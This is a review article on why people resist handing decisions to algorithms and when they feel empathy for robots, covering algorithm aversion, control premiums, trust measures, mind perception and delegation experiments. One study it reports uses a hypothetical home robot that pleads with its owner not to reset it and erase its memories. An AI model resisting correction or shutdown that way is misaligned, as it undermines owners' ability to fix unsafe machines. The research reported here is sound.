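# Human attitudes toward ceding control to machines and empathy for artificial agents

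## What the two attitudes are and how they are measured

Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study human attitudes toward ceding control to machines and empathy for artificial agents. An artificial agent, or "machine" in everyday language, is a robot or program that acts toward goals with some independence. Ceding control to a machine means letting it make or carry out a decision. Feeling empathy for one means responding as if it had feelings to share, whether or not it has any. Several recent studies contradict the common claims that humans resist handing decisions to machines and feel little when someone mistreats a robot, but both questions remain open.

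*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) illustrates the reluctance to cede control with a forecasting task based on university admissions. Participants played an admissions officer, reading the application data of real MBA students and predicting how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made predictions. Participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten predictions, at a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the student's actual rank. The model was more accurate and would have earned them about 40 cents more per person in the first experiment, but most participants who had seen it make forecasts still chose their own.

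The matching study of empathy, *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (Riddoch and Cross, 2021), introduced people in Glasgow to Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. For about ten minutes, participants drew the robot, watched it pretend to vacuum and answered its questions about a shopping list. Later the experimenter handed them a mallet and told them to hit Pepper hard on the head once. Those who stood up to do it learned only then that they would not have to. Of the 65 people interviewed, three refused outright, but many of the others hesitated. One said of Pepper, "I really don't want to hit her in the face."

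Research on these two kinds of case developed separately. Engineers and psychologists working on industrial control and aviation studied trust in automation. Thomas Sheridan argued from 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with automation as it governs how they deal with each other, and laboratory work followed as computers spread in the 1980s. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others studied social responses to computers, and proposed that people treat a machine with even slight human-like cues much as they treat a person. Lee and See drew on Reeves and Nass in their review, *Trust in automation*. But Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, still found the evidence scattered across disciplines, with inconsistent concepts and methods.

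### Advice, delegation and the power to take a decision back

A driver who checks a navigation program's suggested route and then picks a road is taking advice and has not ceded control. Letting the car steer is delegating, and it cedes some control. The driver cedes more if the car has no wheel or brake, because then the driver can't take the decision back.

Experimenters study how people use a machine's advice by making the person a judge and the machine an adviser. The person typically makes an estimate, sees the machine's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight the person puts on the advice is how far they move from their first estimate toward the machine's, divided by the gap between the two estimates. Someone who guesses 40, sees the machine's estimate of 60, and settles on 55 has moved 15 out of 20, a weight of 0.75.

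*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes following a machine's recommendation from delegation, in which a person hands the machine a task they could have done themselves. It lists intervention, in which the person takes back control, as a further behaviour. Participants in the admissions experiment could not intervene because one choice bound them for all ten forecasts. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its output. A refusal to delegate irrevocably is therefore weak evidence of whether the same person would delegate if they kept some control, and even weaker evidence of whether they would listen to advice.

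Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's decision, including one's own, to a machine's even when the machine does at least as well. A patient who prefers a good doctor to a bad program is therefore not showing aversion. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite, giving a machine's judgement more weight than a human's. The term comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which also points out that other researchers often cite the 2015 admissions paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. The 2015 paper did not test that; it studied what happens after people see an algorithm err.

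The control premium measures reluctance to cede control as the expected gain a person gives up to make a decision themselves. Suppose someone would earn $8 on average if the machine chose and $7 if they chose themselves. If they know this and still choose for themselves, they have paid $1 for control. But if they wrongly think their own choices would earn $9, the lost dollar results from misjudging their own skill and isn't evidence that they value control. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only if they ask people what they expect to earn.

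### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions without being able to monitor or control them. Reliance is the act of depending on the other. Lee and See prefer to call trust an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape that attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than the controller saves.

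People can also rely on a machine without trusting it much. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their human teachers more than AI but turned to AI more often. One called it "terrible at math" and added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that heavy use is poor evidence of trust.

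More reliance is not always better. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. Someone who accepts all the advice of a program that is right 90 percent of the time will also be right 90 percent of the time, without having judged any of it.

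### Feeling, understanding and moral concern

Psychologists usually divide empathy into an affective part, sharing another's emotional state, and a cognitive part, understanding what another thinks and feels. *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy toward humanoid robots…?* (Morgante, Susinna and colleagues, 2024) uses this division. For example, a viewer who winces at a video of someone twisting a robot's arm until it cries out is feeling with the robot, which is affective empathy. Another viewer may understand that the cry stands for pain but feel nothing, which is cognitive empathy alone.

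Moral concern is the judgement that how something is treated matters for its own sake. It requires neither of those responses. A person might feel nothing and still oppose the arm-twisting on principle, or wince and see nothing wrong with it. Riddoch and Cross found several combinations of feeling and judgement in their interviews. One participant felt fond and protective of Pepper while insisting, "I know that it's got no emotions." Another compared hitting the robot to smashing a toaster that engineers had spent their working lives perfecting, which is an objection to waste, and perhaps concern for the engineers, rather than concern for the robot.

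Researchers use the word "empathy" loosely. Morgante and colleagues define it in this setting as a capacity to perceive robots as having emotional and psychological states, which is closer to attributing a mind to a robot than to sharing a feeling with it. Three of the 11 studies in their review also concern whether a robot seems empathetic toward people.

### Seeing a mind in a machine

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, as when people complain that the printer hates them. In the study *Endowing a NAO Robot With Practical Social-Touch Perception*, participants touched a small humanoid robot gently or energetically. One participant disliked the energetic touches "as if it was a living creature."

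Mind perception, a narrower concept, is how much mind people see in something. Researchers usually divide it into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. A chess program seems to plan a great deal without feeling anything, while a newborn puppy seems to have strong feelings but little ability to plan. Both dimensions appear in the Pepper interviews. The participant who feared that the robot might "hit me back" attributed agency to it, and the one who thought that "he can probably feel pain" attributed experience. Perceived experience is a fact about the observer, so no measure of it can settle whether the machine is sentient, meaning actually able to feel, including pleasure and pain.

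"Agency" can also refer to a person's *sense of agency*, their feeling of control over their own actions and the consequences. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), in a review of work on human–robot interaction, distinguish it from autonomy, the experience of acting willingly and in line with one's own values. A worker could feel in control of every button press and still feel that the job is no longer their own. Researchers measure autonomy with rating scales and the sense of agency mainly through intentional binding, an effect in which people judge the time between a voluntary action and its result to be shorter than it was.

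### What the measures record and what they can miss

The most common method is to ask participants to rate a statement such as "I trust the agent" on a scale of, say, 1 to 7. Kohn and colleagues identified 30 measures of trust in automation, 16 of which rely on self-report, and found that researchers most often wrote their own, frequently a single question, which makes results hard to compare. Six of the 11 studies in Morgante and colleagues' review of empathy also used questionnaires of the researchers' own design. Ratings also either interrupt the task or depend on participants' memory of it. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, many questionnaires mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention to act. People may also act differently from what they report. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes several experiments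 in which participants' trust ratings did not match their use of the machine, a mismatch that one team named the "trust reliance paradox."

Paid choices get around some of this, because a participant who misstates a preference loses money. Besides bets like the one on the admissions model, researchers use an investment game in which the player sends money to a human or machine partner, hoping that the sum will triple and some of it will come back. The amount sent is the measure of trust. These choices don't show people's reasons, however. Two people may hand the same task to a program, one because it seems excellent and the other because they are too busy to do the work. The sums are also usually small, and someone who bets a dollar on a model may not rely on it for a decision that affects their career.

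The nearest equivalent to a paid choice for measuring empathy is hesitation. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to strike a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot. They timed the delay between the end of the instruction and the blow, and scored a refusal as one second longer than the longest delay. Some participants first read a short story about the robot, which one version called Frank. All participants also completed a standard questionnaire on trait empathy, a person's general tendency to feel for others. Those who scored high on its compassion scale hesitated longer, which is some evidence that the delay partly reflects empathy.

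The time people hesitate before hitting Pepper only partly measures their reluctance to hurt it. When Riddoch and Cross asked people what they had been thinking, 30 of the 65 described working out the sudden change of task, 25 mentioned the cost of the robot, and 18 were preoccupied with the mallet, which was heavier than some had expected. Timing the hesitation counts all of this as reluctance to hurt the robot. It can also understate reluctance, because people may obey despite their feelings. Thirty-seven people said they had not wanted to hit the robot but thought the blow was an essential part of the experiment.

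Politeness and poor memory do not distort physiological measures. Skin conductance rises with sweating and so tracks arousal. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain. To study empathy, researchers look at regions such as the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which belong to a network that is active when people empathise with each other. These regions also respond to much else, so their activity is hard to interpret. Similarly, a jump in skin conductance while someone watches a robot suffer might reflect pity, surprise or the viewer's own discomfort. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* links falling skin conductance to rising trust, but Kohn and colleagues list the signal as an index of both trust and perceived risk. A drop could therefore mean that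 the person trusts the machine more or that the task now seems less dangerous.

Surveys reach far more people than laboratory studies and can cover machines that do not yet exist. But respondents are judging imagined situations, which seems to affect their answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated machines below humans on qualities such as rapport and attentiveness when they imagined the encounter, but not when they had a real one.

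Surveys are also the main source of evidence on generational differences, which can reflect three overlapping effects. An age effect comes from how old people are, a period effect from when the survey takes place, and a cohort effect from when people were born. If 25-year-olds in a 2026 survey are more willing than 65-year-olds to let a program decide, the reason could be their youth or their birth around 2001, and one survey is not enough to tell which. Repeated surveys help, but they cannot separate all three effects without a further assumption, because any two of age, survey year and birth year determine the third to within a year.

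### Comparing results: Cohen's d

Half a point on a trust questionnaire and three seconds of hesitation are in different units. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of individual scores. The result is Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spreads s₁ and s₂ of groups with n₁ and n₂ members:

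s = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

In an invented example, twenty people rate their trust in a machine adviser on a seven-point scale, and twenty others rate a human who gives identical advice. The machine averages 4.4 and the human 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group, so s = 1.2 and d = (4.4 − 5.0) / 1.2 = −0.5. The minus sign means that people trusted the machine less. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the human-adviser group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the machine-adviser group only about 64 percent of the time.

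Zhou and colleagues report a similar measure, Hedges' g, which shrinks d slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. In the invented case, g is −0.49. Both measures are suited to comparing averages. When the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to bet on the model, researchers usually compare the share of people in each group who said yes.

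## Theories of why people keep control and withhold empathy

People may turn down a machine's help because they enjoy choosing, because someone is pushing them to use it, because they see it as a rival, or because they expect it to do badly. Researchers can't tell which explanation applies from a single refusal or a control premium. They have to change something, such as who decides to use the machine or how well it performs, and see whether the resistance changes too.

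### Psychological needs and threatened freedoms

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness, or connection with others. People do well when they can satisfy these needs and badly when something frustrates them. Autonomy in this theory does not require independence. In an example from Glawe and colleagues, a trusted employer who shares the employees' goals can make clear demands without undermining their autonomy.

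Handing a task to a machine therefore need not frustrate anyone's autonomy. Someone who hates bookkeeping and picks a program to do it is acting on their own wishes. The same person might feel a loss of control if a manager imposed the program without explanation. The theory predicts that giving people a real choice and a good reason will reduce resistance, even if the machine does just as much of the work.

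If people instead keep control because they need to feel competent, they should resist ceding it most where doing the task well matters to them. A keen cook might let a robot wash the dishes but refuse to let it season the sauce, however well it could do so.

Researchers have only recently applied these ideas to machines. Jenna Bergdahl of Tampere University told PsyPost, in *New research reveals how basic psychological needs influence attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (2023), that no earlier study had examined how the basic needs relate to attitudes toward AI. Glawe and colleagues found 22 studies of autonomy or the sense of agency in work with robots, and the direction of the effects varied with the setting. Most of the studies concerned the robot's interface or the task, and hardly any examined the decision to adopt a robot, so they are weak evidence on whether frustrated needs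 make people refuse to delegate.

The psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that when something threatens a freedom people believe they have, they become motivated to restore it, and the threatened option becomes more attractive. A driver who has always chosen the route may resent a car that fixes it in advance, while a passenger who never had a say may not mind. The theory also predicts that if a program pressures people to choose one of two investments, some will want the other more than they did before. Self-determination theory predicts frustration in that situation, but it gives no particular reason for the other investment to become more appealing.

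People can also have a practical reason to keep control. Glawe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which, as a machine becomes more autonomous, its operators notice less about the situation and become less able to take over. Operators who stay in charge for this reason are managing a risk, so their reluctance to cede control should fade when errors do little harm or are easy to reverse, whereas reluctance due to a frustrated need might persist.

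### Threats to human uniqueness and resources

Other theories concern the threat that capable machines may pose to people as a group. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, cite research in which describing a robot as autonomous made people see a greater threat to human uniqueness, identity, safety and resources. The description also made them more negative about robots in general and more supportive of halting robotics research.

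A threat to resources involves competition, such as over jobs. It should be strongest among people whose income is at stake, even if they find the work dull. A threat to uniqueness concerns what sets humans apart. It should be strongest for abilities that people consider distinctively human, and it should affect even people who have nothing material to lose. Pauketat and colleagues also mention an "AI effect," in which people try to distinguish humans from advanced AI systems that share human attributes. For example, someone who once considered chess the mark of human intellect might now choose humour.

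Resistance should grow as machines improve if threat is its main cause, but shrink if people avoid machines because they expect poor results, which is the everyday explanation. According to a summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, Simon Friis and James Riley found that much public hesitation about AI is based on performance and should decline as the technology gets better, but that people judge some uses intrinsically inappropriate however well the machine performs. Tracking attitudes to the same task while machines improve at it could therefore help separate doubts about performance, objections of principle and feelings of threat.

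### Five sources of resistance

De Freitas, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*, sort the main sources of resistance to AI into five categories: opacity, emotionlessness, rigidity, autonomy and group membership. Within each category, they separate factors in the AI from factors in the user. Because the classification covers several mechanisms, no single experiment could confirm or refute it. But each category suggests a remedy, and a remedy that works is some evidence for the mechanism. Haslam, a co-author of the paper, describes these remedies in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (2023).

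Machines seem opaque because most people have little idea how they work, and people tend to distrust what they find mysterious. An explanation should help, but a very simple one can make people less likely to follow the machine's recommendations, apparently because the machine no longer seems complex enough for its task. Machines also seem rigid, unable to learn or adapt to an individual. Showing people that a program learns can reduce their resistance to it, and so can calling it "machine learning" instead of an "algorithm."

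People expect machines to be bad at tasks that appear to need feeling, such as giving dating advice, because machines seem emotionless. Describing the advice as the product of quantified personality tests makes it more acceptable. The effect can reverse in embarrassing situations. For example, people seeking medication for a sexually transmitted disease prefer an AI tool, which they see as less judgmental than a person.

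A machine that seems too autonomous threatens people's need for control and safety. Haslam suggests making its movements predictable or keeping a person involved in its decisions, but warns that too much human control can make the decisions worse. Finally, people resist machines for not being human. Haslam compares this to the speciesism that leads people to devalue other animals, and notes that it occurs even toward humanoid machines. Giving a robot a face might therefore make it seem less cold without leading people to see it as one of their own.

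Seeing a machine as opaque, emotionless or rigid mostly lowers people's expectations of how well it will perform, so a good track record should weaken these concerns. It should do less to change the feeling that a machine is too independent or belongs to another group. The belief that a machine has no emotions makes people doubt its dating advice and also gives them a reason not to pity it.

### Perceived feeling and moral concern

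Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner provided the standard account of this second effect in *Dimensions of mind perception* (2007). The thousands of people who took their survey saw adult humans as high in both agency and experience, babies and animals as high in experience but low in agency, and machines as having agency but very little experience.

People hold something responsible if it seems able to plan and control itself, and they care about how others treat it if it seems able to feel. In this account, people withhold empathy from machines because machines seem unable to suffer, however intelligent they are. If so, people should feel no more sympathy for a chess program when its strength doubles, but they should feel some for a toy that seems to whimper in pain. Consistent with this, Pauketat and colleagues report that people are readier to see AI systems as able to act rightly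 or wrongly than as able to be wronged.

How a machine is treated may also affect whether people think it can feel. Pauketat and colleagues cite studies in which people attributed minds and a capacity for pain to harmed digital avatars, and saw more mind in a robot after imagining people treating it kindly. A correlation between perceived feeling and moral concern could therefore partly reflect people inferring feelings from how others treat the machine. Earlier studies also found that emphasising an AI's autonomy increased moral consideration for it. The 2007 account can explain this only if people take autonomy as a sign of feeling, or if agency by itself leads to some moral concern.

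### What leads people to see a mind

Even a very simple machine can seem to have a mind. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) attributes anthropomorphism to three factors: people's knowledge of humans, their wish to understand and predict what something will do, and their wish for company.

People know far more about being human than about being a machine, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things. A human-like face or voice brings it to mind more easily. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) distinguish a robot's human-like features from the conclusions an observer draws about it. If a robot with eyes backs away from someone who approaches, one observer may think it is frightened and another that it is being polite. An engineer who knows the eyes are decorative may think it is neither. Phillips and de Visser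 expect people to anthropomorphise robots less as they learn how robots work, though some will continue to do so readily.

If people anthropomorphise because they want company, lonely people should do it more. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, review evidence that chronically lonely people see more humanity in pets and gadgets, and that people made to feel lonely in an experiment describe their pets as more human-like.

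Waytz and colleagues tested whether the wish to predict a machine's behavior leads people to see a mind in it. They first asked 49 students how often their computers malfunctioned. Students who reported more frequent problems were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own, with a correlation of 0.52. Because unreliable computers might differ from reliable ones in other ways, such as age, the researchers then had 32 people rate 30 robotic gadgets, and varied only whether each gadget was described as predictable. For example, some participants read that they could program Clocky, a furry alarm clock, either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, and that they could not choose which.

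Participants saw more mind in the unpredictable gadgets, rating them 2.02 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.69 for the predictable ones. Both averages are close to "not at all," so few people can have thought the gadgets were conscious. The scale also combined emotions with free will and intentions, so it is unclear how much unpredictability affects perceived feeling, the part that should matter for moral concern. Participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so seeing more mind in a machine did not mean liking it more.

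Losing control of something may lead people to see a mind in it. Waytz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could not control a set of moving marbles used more intentional language about them than people who could, although the first group may simply have had more to say. Harris (2020) suggests that blaming a malfunction on the machine's mind restores some sense of control, because people feel able to predict what a mind will do. An erratic machine could therefore make people both reluctant to delegate to it and more inclined to treat it as having a mind.

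### Automatic social responses or a threshold

Unlike the three-factor theory, the "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA) account holds that people can respond socially to a machine without attributing human qualities to it. Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed that social cues, such as natural language or a role that humans usually fill, trigger social habits automatically. Reeves and Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that the human brain has not evolved quickly enough to adapt to modern media. Participants in Nass's experiments consistently denied treating computers socially, which he and his colleagues took as evidence that the response was automatic.

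von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, summarise some of the findings. People judged a computer with a female voice more competent on love and relationships, and one with a male voice more competent on technology. They gave better ratings to a computer that complimented them, even when they knew that it assigned compliments at random. They also revealed more intimate information after a computer had "disclosed" something about itself.

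In the psychologist Jim Blascovich's threshold model, people respond socially to a figure on a screen only if they are sufficiently convinced that they are communicating with someone. Crude behaviour is enough if they think a human controls the figure, but a figure they know to be a program has to behave very realistically to get the same response. The model therefore predicts that people will respond less strongly to a known machine than to a human who behaves in the same way, especially when the response is deliberate, such as weighing another's opinion.

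Von der Pütten and colleagues tested the threshold model against CASA. Participants talked about themselves to a virtual figure, which some believed was a program and others believed represented a real person. In each group, the figure either gave feedback as a listener would or gave none. The threshold model predicts that people will react much less to the unresponsive figure if they think it is a program. But participants' beliefs hardly affected how they rated the figure or behaved toward it, while its feedback affected both. This favours CASA, particularly a revised version in which more social cues produce a stronger response. Earlier studies gave mixed results. In one, people smiled more and filled more silences when they thought their interviewer was human, but rated the interviewer no differently.

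A later replication did not reproduce a 1994 result that had supported CASA. In the original experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if participants were being polite to the computer that had taught them. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, but also notes that participants may have been polite to both machines because they assumed that all computers share data. The original study had only ten people in each group, so the effect may have been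 smaller than it appeared, or absent, even in 1994.

Researchers disagree about how much of CASA still holds. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats its core assumption as valid, with a possible exception for desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects it to hold for chatbots, which are newer and give richer social cues. It also describes a revised version of CASA in which people apply social habits they have learned specifically for dealing with media. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments typically used single sessions with simple computers, which differ from today's personalised chatbots. In *One size fits all?* (2026), participants were less considerate toward robots than toward humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task for robots. The strong claim that people treat machines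 just as they treat people therefore looks wrong. The weaker claim that social cues move people partway toward doing so is more plausible, and it is compatible with the threshold model.

### Evolutionary mismatch

Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) develop the evolutionary side of this argument in *When a feature becomes a bug*. Humans evolved to read intentions and emotions because doing so helped them cooperate with each other. Robots now give off the same signals, but these abilities did not evolve for dealing with them. This is an evolutionary mismatch, in which a once useful response misfires in a new environment.

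Researchers asked 519 people to imagine that the manufacturer of their home robot had found a defect, which might cause only minor errors or might endanger the household. The manufacturer wanted the owner to reset the robot, which would erase its memories, but the robot pleaded to keep them and appealed to its shared history with the owner. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how certain they were that they would deactivate the robot and how much discomfort they would feel. They also completed questionnaires on empathy, their tendency to anthropomorphise, and "systemizing," an interest in how things work and are organised.

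People with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise were less willing to deactivate the robot. Their willingness was about a third of a point lower for each extra point on the ten-point anthropomorphism scale. Systemizers were more willing to deactivate it. More empathetic people expected to feel more discomfort but were no less willing to do it. People may therefore refuse to harm a machine more because of what they believe about its mind than because they sympathise with it.

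The results are weaker evidence for the mismatch itself. Every participant read the same plea, so the study cannot show whether the plea triggered an evolved response. The robot's face, which ranged from fully human to plainly robotic, did not affect the decision, but participants saw only photographs, which are a limited substitute for meeting a robot. Gray, Gray and Wegner's account also predicts that people who see more mind in machines will be more reluctant to reset them. A better test would be whether people respond socially to a machine even when they know that doing so is mistaken and leaves them worse off, and whether they still do so after long experience. Heyselaar's result suggests that people do not keep responding socially to some machines after long experience with them.

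### Sympathy and threat

Making a machine more human-like could lead people to sympathize with it more but trust it less. People will probably care more about how others treat it if it seems better able to feel, but they may see it as more of a rival if it also seems better able to plan and act for itself. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people found an AI with both cognitive and emotional capacities scarier than an AI with only one of them.

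Appearance may add to the discomfort. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, but that liking drops sharply when they are almost human, a drop known as the "uncanny valley." Proposed explanations include difficulty deciding whether the figure is human, mismatched features such as lifelike skin with artificial eyes, and an evolved avoidance of danger. Mori proposed that liking recovers once the likeness is close enough, but if the discomfort comes from a threat to human uniqueness, a perfect likeness should increase it.

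There is also evidence that sympathy and trust can rise together. *Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) found that people who anthropomorphise more tend to show more moral concern for nonhuman agents and to place more trust and responsibility in them. This could become dangerous. In Hromatko and colleagues' study of a pleading robot, the people most inclined to see minds in things were also the most willing to leave a possibly unsafe machine as it was.

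Whether human-likeness helps or hurts may depend on which mental capacities people attribute to a machine. Phillips and de Visser cite evidence that a robot's face leads people to attribute feelings, social understanding and moral judgement to it, while its body and limbs suggest that it can act on the physical world. A robot with an expressive face and no arms might then attract sympathy without seeming very threatening, and a faceless machine with powerful arms might do the reverse. Some experiments test this idea more directly by describing a machine as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

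The table lists a result that would favour each theory over its rivals.

| Theory | Proposed mechanism | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination: autonomy | People need to act willingly and by their own values | A real choice and a good reason reduce resistance, though the machine does just as much |
| Self-determination: competence | People need to feel effective | People resist most on tasks they take pride in doing well |
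| Reactance | A threatened freedom becomes more attractive | Pressure to use a machine makes people want the alternative more than before |
| Threat to human uniqueness | Capable machines blur what sets humans apart | Resistance grows as machines master "human" abilities, even among people with nothing material to lose |
| Threat to resources | Machines compete with people for work and other goods | Resistance grows mainly among people whose livelihoods are at stake |
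| Five sources of resistance (De Freitas and colleagues) | Machines seem opaque, emotionless, rigid, too autonomous or not one of us | Each problem responds best to its own remedy, such as explanation for opacity |
| Perceived experience (Gray, Gray and Wegner) | People care about what seems able to feel | Signs of feeling increase moral concern more than signs of intelligence do |
| Three-factor theory | Human knowledge, the wish to predict and the wish for company lead people to see minds | Unpredictable machines seem more human-like, as do machines in the eyes of lonely people |
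| Computers Are Social Actors | Social cues trigger social habits automatically | People respond to the cues even when they know it is a machine and deny responding socially |
| Threshold model | People respond once a figure seems enough like a real partner | Realistic behaviour matters much more when people believe they face a program |
| Uncanny valley | Almost-human figures are unsettling | Liking drops near the human boundary and recovers beyond it |
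| Evolutionary mismatch | Evolved social responses misfire on machines | Social responses persist despite knowledge, cost and long experience |

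## Experiments in which people choose whether to hand over a decision

### Errors, adjustments and advice

In the admissions experiment, participants who had seen the statistical model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 361 participants to four groups before they made their choice. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how each student had ranked. A second saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true ranks, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and the fourth had no practice.

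Dietvorst and colleagues think people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after the same mistake. A driver who takes a detour on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably dismiss the mistake, but might stop trusting a navigation program that had suggested the same detour. Participants showed the same pattern when they chose between the model and an anonymous stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole reason. People were more willing to use the model if they had not seen it make mistakes, so the experiment does not show a general dislike of machines.

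In their follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to estimate how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and warned them that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use either the model's estimates unchanged or only their own, 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates, 73 percent did. People who could change the model's estimates also forecast more accurately and earned larger bonuses, because more of them used the model.

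In another follow-up experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model. Someone who only wants to correct the model's errors should prefer a larger allowance, because a small one cannot fix an estimate that is off by 30 percentiles. People therefore seem to value having some control, however little. Those who could move each estimate by up to 10 percentiles moved it by less than 5 on average. People who can alter a model's forecast cede less control over it, so these experiments do not show that people come to accept full delegation.

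In six experiments by Logg and colleagues, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although they knew nothing about how the algorithm worked. They gave too little weight to advice in general, though. This fits with the admissions result because Logg's participants kept the final say, and because they had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, as Schaap and Bosse (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm aversion*. A person can also trust a program more than a stranger and still trust their own judgement most.

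### Working out a control premium

Economists have usually assumed that people value choosing only as a way to get what they want. If some people also value choosing for its own sake, that could explain why managers keep decisions they would do better to delegate. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, list Owens and colleagues (2014) among several studies that document this intrinsic preference, which the control premium measures in money.

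Suppose someone can win $10 by solving a puzzle, or can let a delegate try and win the $10 if the delegate succeeds. The person solves such puzzles 60 percent of the time, so trying alone is worth $6 on average. An experimenter offers delegates with better and better chances of success, and notes when the person first hands over the puzzle. Someone who cared only about the money would do so as soon as the delegate's chance passed 60 percent. If this person holds out until it reaches 75 percent, the control premium is:

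(0.75 − 0.60) × $10 = $1.50

Caution about risk cannot explain the $1.50. Both options pay either $10 or nothing, so the one with better odds is better for cautious and bold people alike. Overconfidence can explain it, however. If the person believes that they solve 72 percent of such puzzles, most of the premium comes from that mistake:

- value placed on control: (0.75 − 0.72) × $10 = $0.30
- cost of overconfidence: (0.72 − 0.60) × $10 = $1.20

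The premium can also be negative. Someone who solves 60 percent of the puzzles but hands them to a delegate who solves only 55 percent gives up 50 cents to avoid deciding. Freundt, Herz and Kopp found in *Choosing (not) to choose* that most people valued choosing even when it brought no practical benefit, while a substantial minority disliked it. The average premium could therefore be near zero even if people have strong preferences in both directions.

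To test whether people are averse to machines in particular, the experimenter has to repeat the procedure with a human delegate and a machine. A person who hands the puzzle to a human at 75 percent but to a program only at 80 percent gives up an extra 50 cents because the delegate is a machine. The other $1.50 has nothing to do with machines. If people can only choose between themselves and a program, the experimenter can measure the full $2 but can't tell how much of it is due to the delegate being a machine.

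### Reluctance to delegate to humans and machines alike

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, compared human and machine delegates in two paid laboratory experiments. One involved hiring, which requires judging people, and the other involved forecasting, which is more analytical. The experiments also differed in the kind and number of decisions. In both, each participant stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a human, so any difference could not be due to one group being more trusting than the other.

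Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that these delegates performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI. In the puzzle example, they would hand the puzzle to a program only at 70 percent and to a human only at 75 percent, when the sensible point for both is 60 percent.

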